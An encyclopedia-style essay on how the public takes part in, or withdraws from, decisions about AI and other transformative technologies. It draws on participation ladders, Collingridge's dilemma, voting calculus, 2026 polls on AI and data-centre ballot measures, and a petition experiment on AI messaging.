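# Public participation in decisions about transformative technology

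## Where decisions about technology are made and how the public can enter them

Public participation in decisions about technology means any act by which members of the public try to influence how a society develops and uses a technology, from voting to sitting on a citizens' panel. It matters especially for transformative technologies, which change how a whole society works, as electricity did and as many people expect AI to do. The opposite is withdrawal, when people take no part, for whatever reason, in decisions that affect them and that they could try to influence. Some people regard withdrawal from decisions about AI as a major risk in itself. Whether they are right depends partly on where those decisions are made and what the public can do in each place.

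### One AI system, from research to use

The company that develops a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, decides whether to train it, what data to use and what rules the finished model should follow. Outsiders have no formal role in most of these decisions. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) points out that private organisations handle much of the governance of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values people want them to have. Customers can still put pressure on the company by boycotting it, and its staff can petition or strike. Workers elsewhere can bargain over how their own employers use such models, as Hollywood's screenwriters did when they went on strike in 2023. Investors decide whether the company can afford the training, and shareholders in a listed company can usually vote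 at its general meeting, though those with small holdings have little influence on the result.

The model also needs a data centre, and that decision falls to local government. In Saline Township, Michigan, the township board approved a property tax break for a very large data centre that Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Related Digital are building. A resident and her attorney then appealed to the state tax commission, arguing that the township had skipped crucial steps, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break, an attorney argues* (2026).

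Residents can also speak at board meetings, petition for a ballot measure or try to recall the officials, though recalls are hard to achieve. Figueroa Nogueira (2026) reported in *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights* that at least 28 officials in eight Michigan communities had faced recall efforts over data centres. Apparently only one, a city councillor in Mason, would be on the November ballot, because the other petitions had faulty wording or did not comply with the signature rules. The officials said they had little power to keep data centres out.

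Legislatures set the general law, and the public reaches them through elections, letters, protests and campaign groups. Legislation is slow. The EU's AI Act was proposed in 2021 and did not become final until 2024. Agencies write and enforce detailed rules under such laws. In the United States, an agency must usually publish a proposed rule and accept written comments from anyone before adopting it. Standards bodies turn a legal duty such as "accuracy" into tests that a company can run. Their drafts are often open to comment, but the committees are so technical that few people attend unless an employer pays for their time. This gives industry an advantage that could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest.

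Courts can reopen decisions made by other bodies. In Georgia, residents and environmental advocates sued over a county's handling of a proposed OpenAI data centre, and one of their complaints concerned public input (Krugman, *Georgia Residents Sue Over OpenAI Data Center*, 2026). Companies can sue too. After Gibraltar, Michigan, passed a moratorium on data centres, the developers of a 100-megawatt project sued the city (Allnutt, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*, 2026).

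Last, a hospital, school or employer decides to use the finished model, and patients, parents or employees can object or bargain over the terms.

These forms of participation give the public very unequal power. Voting carries the most formal power, but people vote on legislators and, in some places, on buildings, not directly on what an AI model will be able to do. To influence that, they have to work through the company or through a law that binds it. The forms also differ in who initiates them. Hearings, comment periods and citizens' panels are invited participation, because an authority or company sets them up. Strikes, boycotts, protests and most lawsuits need no invitation.

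### Grading participation by the power it gives

The best-known scale is the ladder that the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein proposed in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Its examples come from federal anti-poverty and urban renewal schemes, above all Model Cities, which paid city governments to plan the improvement of poor neighbourhoods. The ladder has eight rungs, from the bottom up:

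1. Manipulation: officials put residents on a committee with no real function and use their names as a sign of support.
2. Therapy: officials treat the participants as the problem, for instance by enlisting public-housing tenants in clean-up campaigns while arbitrary evictions go undiscussed.
3. Informing: information flows one way, often too late to affect the plan.
4. Consultation: officials collect views through surveys, meetings and hearings, with no assurance that they will take account of them.
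5. Placation: citizens advise or hold a few seats, and officials keep the right to decide.
6. Partnership: both sides negotiate and share decisions, under ground rules that neither can change alone.
7. Delegated power: citizens hold a majority of seats on the deciding body, or a veto.
8. Citizen control: residents run the programme or institution themselves.

Arnstein classed the first two rungs as non-participation, the next three as tokenism and the top three as citizen power. A single neighbourhood could move far up the ladder, as the Hill in New Haven, Connecticut, did. Officials there held a meeting of 300 residents on a Model Cities proposal they had already drafted, called for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic, and described this as participation in planning. Residents responded by demanding control. They ended up with their own corporation, which received $110,000 of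 the city's $117,000 planning grant and held eleven of the twenty-one seats on the board. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared any significant power with residents. Arnstein wrote that in all but one of those, this happened because citizens angrily demanded power rather than because the city offered it.

Arnstein defined participation as citizen power, so by her definition a hearing that changes nothing hardly counts. The broader definition, which counts any attempt at influence, suits the question of withdrawal better, because a person who files a comment that no official reads has failed to influence the decision but has not withdrawn from it. Arnstein also warned that the ladder simplifies, since real programmes might need 150 rungs and neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc.

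Practitioners more often use the five-level spectrum from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a professional body. Each level comes with a promise to the public.

| Level | What the authority sets out to do | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give people balanced and objective information | To keep them informed |
| Consult | Get feedback on analysis, options or decisions | To listen, acknowledge concerns and report how the input influenced the decision |
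| Involve | Work with people throughout, so that it understands and considers their concerns | To reflect those concerns in the options, and report how the input influenced the decision |
| Collaborate | Work as partners on each part of the decision, including the choice of solution | To build people's advice into the decision as far as possible |
| Empower | Leave the final decision to the public | To carry out what people decide |

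The two scales look alike but reflect different judgements. Arnstein called consultation a sham when nothing else accompanies it, while IAP2 treats every level as legitimate, depending on the goals, time, resources and level of concern. IAP2's scale also has no counterpart to Arnstein's manipulation and therapy. Landscape Partnership's *Spectrum of Public Participation*, a guide for practitioners, criticises it for showing only participation at its best and leaving out what follows when an authority breaks its promise. Both scales describe roles within a process that somebody runs, so neither has a level for strikes or lawsuits, even though pressure of that kind put many of Arnstein's citizens on the upper rungs.

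Three recent cases show how the scales apply to AI. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided local ballot measures to restrict data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 measures. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, and that voters elsewhere banned data centres or halted planned ones. More than half of the measures started as citizens' initiatives. These votes count as "empower" and are at or near the top of Arnstein's ladder, but each decided only whether data centres could be built in one municipality.

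The PRISM Alignment Dataset sits much lower on Arnstein's ladder. Its researchers surveyed 1,500 people from different countries to find out how views on AI behaviour vary between cultures. Arnstein listed attitude surveys among the most common methods of consultation, and PRISM counts as consultation at most, since no developer had to act on the answers. Most of what AI users can do gives them no more influence than that. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) applies Arnstein's ladder to AI and places users in conventional AI development at "informing" or "consultation" at best.

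Collective Constitutional AI, a project of the AI company Anthropic, is harder to classify. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. The participants supplied the content of the rules, which sounds like "collaborate". But the company chose the question, the participants and the method for turning votes into training, and it kept the decision about which model to release. Keeping that decision suggests placation on Arnstein's ladder. The classification depends on which decision is being judged, because the participants had real power over the text of one experimental set of principles but none over the company's products.

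### Opinion, salience and participation

Public opinion is the distribution of views in a population, whether or not anyone acts on them. Salience is the weight people give an issue compared with others, especially when they vote. The data-centre votes show why it is a mistake to infer one from the other.

People participated by voting, and by Mahoney's figures 77% of them rejected data-centre development. They seem to have been more concerned about household and local issues than about AI. Jamil Davis, an organiser who canvassed in northern Florida that autumn, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also lists energy bills and land use among voters' concerns. A no vote prompted by electricity bills doesn't show whether the voter likes or dislikes chatbots.

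*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared surveys from 2022 and 2023 and found that acceptance of AI had fallen, and that people accepted it more readily in medical diagnosis than in hiring. People cannot express that distinction by voting on a building. The fall in acceptance was sizeable, but it involved no political act. Survey answers are also limited by what respondents know is possible. Arnstein described poor mothers who kept naming playgrounds as their greatest need, and suspected that they would have answered differently had they known that free health insurance was an option.

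### Collingridge's dilemma and the timing of participation

The value of each of these ways to take part also depends on when people use it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in its development, a technology is easy to steer, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify steering it. By the time those effects are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). This happens because the technology becomes entrenched as other technologies come to depend on it, people and institutions adjust to it, and those who profit from it defend it.

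Generative AI fits the pattern in at least one respect: many of its risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely, as *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes. But the dilemma is only a tendency. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) observes that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, finds that industrial democracies have often avoided the dilemma. This was easiest where a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as through air pollution or energy demand, because regulators could foresee the effects without fully understanding the technology. Control was harder where the risk depended on how people respond to a technology, or where its capabilities were diffuse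 and poorly defined.

Before construction starts, engineers can estimate how much power and water an AI system's data centre will use, so residents can judge the proposal early and on decent evidence. The model's effects on work, politics or security are harder to predict because they depend largely on what millions of people do with it. This may partly explain why public participation has been much more visible over data centres than over models, although only the data centres come with a local vote.

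Timing matters even for the data center buildings. Officials in a township south of Lansing, Michigan, told developers to "cease all efforts" only days after the developers announced that they were exploring a site (House, 2026, *Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin*). At Saline, construction was under way when the resident appealed, and the appeal concerned the tax break.

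Early participation therefore matters most for choices that will be hard to undo: whether to build at all, on what conditions, and what evidence would be a reason to stop. Mushkani and colleagues draw a similar lesson from nine participatory AI projects, where early engagement revealed ethical and cultural problems before they became entrenched, while late consultation often felt tokenistic. But people consulted early are judging something that is not yet in its final form. Any views that officials gathered when the AI Act was proposed in 2021 would have predated ChatGPT, and acceptance of AI shifted measurably within a single year after that.

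Collingridge's answer was to make decisions easier to correct. He favoured keeping several technical options open, avoiding high fixed costs, and preferring many small units to a few huge ones, so that a society could find a mistake quickly and afford to reverse it. He also wanted debate to continue for as long as a technology is in use, which implies hearing the public repeatedly, including before each commitment that would be hard to reverse. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly recommends that governments act on the best evidence available, state the uncertainties, monitor the results and revise.

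Genus and Stirling find two weaknesses in this programme. Collingridge never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how to make sure those people have influence when others hold far more power. Critics also say that later attempts to involve the public "upstream", at the research stage, stay marginal because the important commitments are made elsewhere, often earlier still. A language model company would repeat this problem if it raised the money, ordered the computers and chose what to train before convening a panel on how the chatbot should behave.

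## What public withdrawal is and the different reasons for it

Public withdrawal, or disengagement, means not taking part, for any reason. Some people stay away because they expect a company to consult them only after it has made its main commitments, which is a fair reason. Others trust whoever is deciding, can't get to the meeting, or never noticed that there was a decision.

This definition concerns acts, so a person who holds a strong opinion but never acts on it has still withdrawn. Withdrawal is also specific to a decision, so someone can fight a data centre and still take no part in setting rules for the models that run in it. The definition applies only where people could try to influence the decision. An AI company's customers abroad cannot vote for the legislators who regulate it, so they have not withdrawn from that election, though they may have withdrawn from a petition they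 were free to sign.

A person's absence from political discussion is weak evidence that they are unwilling to take part. In *Who Wants To Deliberate*, Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (2010) distinguish between people who do not take part under present conditions, people who would refuse even a good opportunity, people who agree to come and then don't, and people who come but stay silent. The main reasons for withdrawal differ in what the person believes and in what would change their mind.

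| Reason | What the person believes | What would bring them back |
|---|---|---|
| Rational ignorance | My effort will almost certainly not change the result, so learning about it is a waste of time | Cheaper information, a close contest, or a small group in which one person counts for more |
| Resignation | I want control over this, but nothing I do will give it to me | A way of refusing or objecting that works |
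| Low political efficacy | I can't understand politics, or the system does not respond to people like me | Help with the subject, or proof that earlier input changed something |
| Trusting delegation | Other people can decide this well enough without me | Signs that those people are serving themselves |
| Exclusion by cost or design | I would take part if I could afford to, or if anyone asked me | An invitation, and a lower cost in time or money |
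| Unreflective acceptance | Technology simply arrives, and there is nothing to decide | Noticing that there is a choice |

### Rational ignorance and the calculus of voting

The idea of rational ignorance comes from the American economist Anthony Downs, who assumed in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957) that people gather information only as long as they expect it to be worth more than it costs them. Political information helps a voter choose the right party, but that choice affects the result only if the vote decides the election. This almost never happens, so even a small cost outweighs the expected benefit. Downs concluded that ignorance of politics is "a highly rational response to the facts of political life" rather than apathy. He allowed for exceptions, since people may enjoy following politics, expect a very close result, hope to sway other voters, or need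 the information to lobby. Lobbying most benefits those whose income depends on the policy.

Political scientists usually write the voter's decision as a sum:

R = pB − C + D

R is the net reward for voting, p is the probability that one vote decides the election, B is the benefit to the voter if the better side wins, and C is the cost of voting, mostly time. D is whatever the voter gets from voting itself, such as the satisfaction of doing a duty. Looking back on the 1968 article that introduced D, Riker and Ordeshook (2006) wrote in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* that they had mainly wanted to show that people respond logically to how competitive an election is. They acknowledged the question of whether D made the theory a tautology. The worry is that a large enough D can explain any vote, so no behaviour could count against the theory.

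Suppose that p is 1 in 10 million and that the voter would be $10,000 better off under one candidate. Then pB is a tenth of a cent. If voting takes an hour that the voter values at $15, B would have to exceed $150 million for voting to be worthwhile without D. Those odds are close to the best in an American presidential election. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) put the odds a week before the 2008 election at roughly 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. The national average was 1 in 60 million, which would reduce pB to a sixtieth of a cent.

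The result is very different for a voter who cares about other people, as Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued in 2007. Science News' *Counting how votes count* illustrates their argument with round numbers. If the better candidate's victory is worth $100 to each of 300 million people, B is $30 billion, and at odds of 1 in 10 million pB is $3,000. At the average odds for 2008, it would be $500. Even someone who values a stranger's dollar at one cent would value the $3,000 at $30, which is more than the hour cost.

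A larger electorate does not weaken the argument, because the total benefit grows with the population while p, the chance that one vote decides the election, shrinks at about the same rate. Edlin and his co-authors assumed that in a close race each candidate's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 47% and 53%. With 130 million voters, that range contains about 7.8 million possible totals, so the chance of a tie is about 1 in 8 million.

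*A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) presents a more general proof by the philosopher Toby Ord. In an election with *n* voters, the underdog wins in about *n*/2 of the possible counts, with a total probability of *u*. If the probabilities have a single peak, on the favourite's side, they fall steadily from a tie towards larger underdog wins. A tie is therefore at least as likely as the average underdog win, so p is at least 2*u*/*n*. In a township of 2,000 voters where the underdog has a one-in-ten chance, p is at least 1 in 10,000. A resident with $10,000 at stake in a data-centre vote then has an expected gain from voting of at least $1, a thousand times the presidential figure. The proof does not cover elections with an extra layer such as the electoral college.

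The $3,000 depends heavily on the stakes the voter assumes. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2008), in *Vote for Charity's Sake*, put the value to others of a vote in a battleground state at $30,000 to $50,000, which at the same odds implies a difference of $1,000 to $1,700 for every American. Nobody can measure such a figure. The voter may also be wrong about which candidate is better. If the voter is 60% confident, the expected benefit falls from $3,000 to $600 (60% of $3,000 minus 40% of $3,000), and at 50% it falls to zero. But this also gives the altruistic voter a reason to study the candidates, since going from 50% to 60% confidence would be worth $600 to other people. Downs's argument for staying ignorant is therefore much weaker for people who vote to benefit others.

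Morris Fiorina, a political scientist at Stanford, told Science News that people who vote to affect the outcome are deluding themselves and that people really vote for the pleasure of it. Edlin replied that voting to affect the result can be reasonable, whatever people's actual motives. The two claims are compatible. Gelman doesn't think people vote because it is economically rational, and he considers voting rational only for some people, in close elections with high stakes.

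The same calculation applies to other kinds of participation if p is the chance that a comment, a speech at a hearing or a strike changes the decision. It also helps distinguish the reasons for withdrawal. Resigned people put p at zero. Those who trust the decision-makers see a small B, because they expect an acceptable result either way. Exclusion raises C, and people who accept a technology without reflection never make the calculation.

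### Resignation and low political efficacy

In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) describe people who want to control the information digital companies have about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow call this condition digital resignation and consider it a rational response to surveillance. It differs from indifference because these people still want control. Companies benefit from this resignation, and Draper and Turow argue that routine corporate practices encourage the feeling of helplessness. A familiar example would be a consent box whose only alternative is losing the service. A user who has seen enough of these boxes may reasonably stop reading them.

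Grover, Widera and Ananny (2025), in *Data disaffection*, extend the idea from individuals to institutions and put more weight on shared feeling. They argue that people learn to accept data accumulation as inevitable, and that the structures around them cultivate that acceptance. Both works offer theories of how resignation arises, not estimates of how common it is. The theories apply easily to AI, where a person may object to their writing being used as training data but see no practical way to stop it.

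Low political efficacy is broader than resignation. Internal efficacy is a person's belief that they can understand politics, and external efficacy is the belief that the system responds to people like them. A software engineer who knows exactly how a company collects data can be resigned about privacy and still have high internal efficacy. Another person may follow a debate on AI in schools but say nothing because they believe only experts are entitled to speak.

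Someone with low internal efficacy needs time, explanation and perhaps a discussion in ordinary language. None of that helps a person who understands the issue but expects officials to ignore them. That person needs to see that earlier input changed something, so the IAP2 promise to report how comments influenced a decision is useful if they did influence it. People with low external efficacy can also be right that officials will ignore them, as New Haven residents would have been before they demanded control.

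### Trusting delegation and "stealth democracy"

Some people stay out because they are content to let others decide. The best-known account of this view is *Stealth Democracy* (2002), by the American political scientists Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, who ran a national survey and focus groups in 1998. It concludes that most Americans do not want to make political decisions, give much input or know the details. They want democratic procedures to exist but not to be routinely visible, like a stealth bomber. Many believe Americans share the same basic goals, so they see debate and compromise as a sign that something has gone wrong.

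This delegation depends on people believing that decision-makers aren't serving themselves. According to Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, people dislike politics, but they dislike even more the thought of decision-makers enriching themselves at everyone else's expense. They get involved to prevent that, which can look like eagerness to participate. If they are right, an honest and competent AI regulator would lead people to pay less attention to AI policy, and a scandal would lead them to pay attention again.

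Neblo and colleagues tested whether people who seem apathetic have withdrawn in frustration and would take part if politics were more reasonable and responsive. They asked one large national sample how willing they were to deliberate, varying the features of the forum, and invited another to a real discussion with their member of Congress. Many more people were willing than sceptics expected, and those least likely to take part in ordinary partisan politics were the most interested. The team considered it "deeply misleading" to portray Americans as so desperate to avoid politics that they would accept rule by the rich or by experts (University of Colorado Boulder, 2011).

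The real invitation makes this stronger evidence than a survey alone, since people often overstate their civic virtue. It is also better evidence of why people are absent than the 1998 survey and focus groups, which recorded attitudes to politics as it was. But an online or in-person conversation with a member of Congress is an unusually attractive offer, and accepting it once takes far less effort than following a technical rule through two years of drafting. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse may still be right about the public's appetite for sustained work.

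Later research complicates the idea that some people are content to delegate decisions. Hibbing, Theiss-Morse and colleagues (2021), in *Who Do the People Want to Govern?*, proposed that people want elites to keep making the important decisions, but only after gaining a deep appreciation of the problems ordinary people face. Someone with this view would object to an AI agency that never talked to the public, even if it was honest. *Are Stealth Democrats Really Committed to Democracy?* (2022) reports an online survey of 1,500 Americans from November 2018, in which many of those who preferred politics without debate or compromise were also willing to support leaders who would bend the rules for their own supporters. Part of what looks like trust in neutral decision-makers may therefore be a wish for leaders who take one's side.

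### Exclusion by cost or design

Some people would take part if it were easier, or if someone asked them. Neblo and colleagues cite a survey by Cook, Delli Carpini and Jacobs in which 85% of those who had not attended a meeting on public issues said that nobody had ever invited them. Their absence doesn't show that they refused to take part, though they might not have come if invited. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, however, deny that difficult registration or a shortage of places to talk explains low participation.

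Cost keeps people off standards committees and away from hearings held during working hours. People can also be excluded by design, as a by-product of someone else's strategy. According to Columbia World Projects' *Deliberation and Competition* (2026), participants in a meeting on American parties agreed that both major parties concentrate on a small group of likely voters, write off places where they expect to lose, and are absent from local life for most of the year. The participants described a vicious cycle, worst in communities with low turnout, in which campaigns skip people who seldom vote, and those people then have even less reason to vote.

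Exclusion is the hardest reason to fit into the definition, because people can withdraw only if they could have tried to take part. If a law or a locked door leaves them no way to do so, they have been shut out rather than withdrawn. People who could have taken part only by accepting serious hardship do count as withdrawn, but the term doesn't imply that they are to blame.

### Unreflective acceptance

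The American political theorist Langdon Winner called this "technological somnambulism". In *Technologies as Forms of Life* (1983), he wrote that people "willingly sleepwalk through the process of reconstituting the conditions of human existence". He argued that technologies restructure how people live, in addition to having good and bad effects, and that people adopt them without asking whether they want to live that way.

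Winner blamed two beliefs in particular. One is that tools are neutral, so only their use deserves judgement. The other is technological determinism, the idea that technology develops along its own path and society has to adapt. According to the course notes *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, he found determinism too sweeping and too passive because it ignores real choices that come up along the way. For example, an employer who introduces an AI system to write first drafts also decides how junior staff will learn to write, whether or not anyone in the office thinks of it as a decision.

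Sleepwalkers differ from the rationally ignorant, who know there is an issue and judge it not worth studying, and from the resigned, whose wish for control has been frustrated. Easier access to information or a convenient meeting would do little for sleepwalkers until they saw that there was a choice to make. The Jung Page's *On Technologies as Forms of Life and Other Matters* quotes Winner's own prompt: "As we 'make things work,' what kind of world are we making?" The concept's weakness is that an observer can easily apply it to someone who has thought about a technology and likes it.

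### Four hard cases

Someone who uses AI heavily, dislikes it and never votes on it has withdrawn from any decision about AI that they could have tried to affect, because neither using a product nor disliking it is an attempt to influence a collective decision. If they vote in general elections on other grounds, such as taxes, they are politically active but still absent on this issue. Heavy use despite dislike suggests resignation, but AI may also matter less to them than the issues they do vote on. Their usage figures would be the same in both cases, so they are a poor measure of consent.

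A citizen who trusts a regulator after checking its record has, by the definition, withdrawn from its current decisions, because checking the record does not influence the regulator. The definition ignores the reason for an absence. This may seem unfair to someone so conscientious, but the definition would be less useful if it counted only absences that look bad. The citizen who checks is also better placed than one who trusts blindly, because they would notice if the record got worse.

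Someone who boycotts a product but ignores politics has withdrawn from the legislature's decisions, but is participating in the company's if they hope to change what it does. A person who cancels a chatbot subscription because the answers are dull is participating in neither. The difference is their aim, which the company cannot tell from a cancellation. Similarly, someone who stays home on election day as a public protest is trying to influence something, unlike someone who forgot to vote.

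A person who lets an AI system form their political views still participates if they vote. Downs would not have found this strange, because most voters get their facts from others, and he pointed out that those who supply a biased selection of facts gain more than their share of influence. An AI system that explains a ballot measure in two minutes also reduces the effort of becoming informed, so it could bring some of the rationally ignorant back. In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Sorota fears that people will hand over more and more of their collective judgement, partly because representative government has already made deference a habit. The definition does not capture this loss, because it covers whether people act, not how independently they think. If a million voters adopt one system's conclusions without examining them, turnout is high, but the election reflects much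 less judgement than the vote count suggests. The definition does apply when an AI agent files comments that its owner has never read, because the owner's only attempt at influence is switching the agent on.

### What the same low turnout can mean

Suppose a city invites comments on a plan for its police to use AI and receives nine. The residents may be content with the plan. They may have given up on the council, or they may never have seen the notice, which the city published only in English on a page that few people visit. An official who wants to go ahead will be tempted to assume that the residents are content.

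When people stay away from public deliberation, their absence shows what they expect from their own effort, but not how much they care about the result. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, whom Neblo and colleagues quote, made a serious argument that people who stay away don't value taking part. If spending a day on the issues were worthwhile, he argued, nobody would have to pay voters to do it. But Downs's reasoning undermines that inference. Each voter may gain a great deal from living among well-informed voters and almost nothing from becoming one, so all of them stay ignorant and all of them are worse off.

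A city can tell these reasons apart by changing the conditions and seeing who comes. If it telephoned residents, translated the plan and held a meeting on a Saturday, the people kept away by the burden of taking part or the design of the process would appear. If it dropped part of an earlier plan because of public comments and announced that it had done so, some of those who stayed away out of despair might return. Neither step would draw many of the people who stayed away because they were content. They would be more likely to come after a newspaper reported that the police chief owned shares in the supplier. That report could drive the despairing further away by confirming what they already thought of the council.

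In practice the reasons mix. A shift worker who misses several hearings may conclude that the council prefers it that way, and may later ignore an invitation to a meeting that would have suited them. By then the council would have to both offer a more convenient time and give them a reason to believe that coming was worth the trouble.

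## Whether people have withdrawn from decisions about AI

Researchers have surveyed opinions about AI far more often than they have counted attempts to influence decisions about it. Opinion surveys can show whether people stay out of these decisions because they don't care what happens, but not whether people have withdrawn, because the surveys don't measure participation.

### What people think of AI

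Americans have grown more worried about AI while using it more. In June 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults and found that 52% felt more concern than excitement about AI's growing role in everyday life. In 2021 the share had been 37%. Only 9% were more excited, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. In a February survey of 5,119 adults, about half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily (Gottfried, Bishop et al., *Americans and AI 2026*). Adults under 30 used AI more than older adults did and were also more likely to expect it to harm society and themselves.

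Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. About two-thirds of adults said so in the February survey, and only 2% said too slowly. In a poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and a quarter at about the right pace (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly" (76% to 54%).

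A third poll, of 1,502 registered voters in September, put the figure at half. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that the poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a failed congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. A poll for such a group might be expected to exaggerate concern, so the lower figure probably comes from different wording or a different sample.

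Demand for regulation is just as widespread. In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from the previous December, and 12% wanted less, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026). In a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans that month, 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI and Data Centers* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026). Among registered voters in September, 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, according to *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

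Both October surveys found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and heavy AI users wanted more regulation. Among daily users, 73% told the California researchers that the government was doing too little.

The European evidence is older or narrower but points in a similar direction. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late 2024, 64% of people in the United States, Germany and Italy wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that 1,800 respondents in the United Kingdom averaged 5.07 on a seven-point scale of agreement with four statements about AI's dangers, including that people risk losing control over their lives as AI takes over decision-making. All four statements were warnings, so respondents who tend to agree with any statement they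 are given would have raised the average.

*Beyond Positive Response Rates*, an analysis of an EU-wide survey on AI at work, finds that Europeans' attitudes also depend on how much authority an employer gives to the algorithm. Even when it would only gather extra information on job applicants, 43% were positive and 50% negative. Younger people, managers and those who knew their workplace used AI were more favourable.

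### How much AI matters to voters

Far fewer people put AI near the top of their concerns. Navigator Research asked Americans to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7% included AI. The share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest increase for any issue that year. By then AI was level with crime and taxes but well behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%).

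In June, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI. Even if everyone who put AI in their top five issues was in that group, about three in five of the concerned would have left it out of their top five. This comparison is approximate because it combines two pollsters' results from different months.

AI ranks lower among people's concerns when they have to be more selective. It came last of the 13 issues that voters said they cared about in the September poll that Gold reported. On election day in November, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

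Data centres were not the most important issue in the exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) either, although more than half of voters called them a major factor in their vote. A voter can call several issues a major factor but only one the most important. Concern about data centres is also not the same as concern about AI.

People who consider AI a low priority are less likely to take part in decisions about it, but they may still do so. A person who ranks AI sixth among public issues may still attend a hearing if someone proposes a data centre next door. The same person is unlikely to follow a bill on testing AI models, which takes longer to understand and has no obvious connection to their neighbourhood.

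### Saying and doing: the petition experiment

Battiston and colleagues tested whether political messages about AI make people want policy and act to get it. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024, and randomly assigned each person to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician or to read nothing.

The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI to keep the country at the cutting edge. The pessimistic one predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers and make the transition fair. The balanced one called the future uncertain, mentioned both good and bad effects, and promised both kinds of policy. Readers had to answer questions about their statement correctly before continuing.

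Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene, gave two arguments for their answer and picked the policies they liked from a list of nine. Next, they could choose one of three petitions, whose texts matched the three statements, or decline them all. On the last screen, those who had chosen a petition got a link to sign it on Change.org.

Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The statements changed the answers as follows, in percentage points:

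| Statement read | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses | Gives pro-market arguments | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | +8.3 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | +2.9 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The balanced statement therefore made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to sign any petition. It mainly reduced willingness to sign the optimistic petition, while the optimistic statement mainly reduced willingness to sign the pessimistic one. The fall in willingness came from people who had no clear view beforehand of how AI would affect jobs. In the United States, each statement reduced willingness by about five points. The falls in Germany and Italy were smaller and could have been due to chance, although the differences between the countries were not significant.

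The results suggest that people became slightly less willing to act when a politician told them that AI would bring benefits, whether or not the politician also mentioned harms. The paper's conclusion that politicising AI reduces mobilisation is too broad, because the pessimistic statement was just as political as the others and had no such effect.

The gap between intention and action was much larger than any of these effects. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The balanced petition received 52% of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%.

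Part of the gap may come from the procedure. The polling company did not allow the researchers to show the petition link when they asked about signing, so people reached it only after several more questions. Some may also have disliked signing in public, a reluctance the researchers had tried to reduce by adding about 30 fake signatures to each petition. The researchers could not match real signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows only the effects on declared willingness to sign.

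The 3% is weak evidence that people are passive about AI, because there was no petition on another subject, such as rents or hospital waiting times, for comparison. People may fail to follow through just as often on issues they care about more. Battiston and colleagues instead saw the 3% as a sign of engagement and calculated that it would amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States. That calculation assumes a whole population would behave like people who had just taken a survey about AI and then received a direct link.

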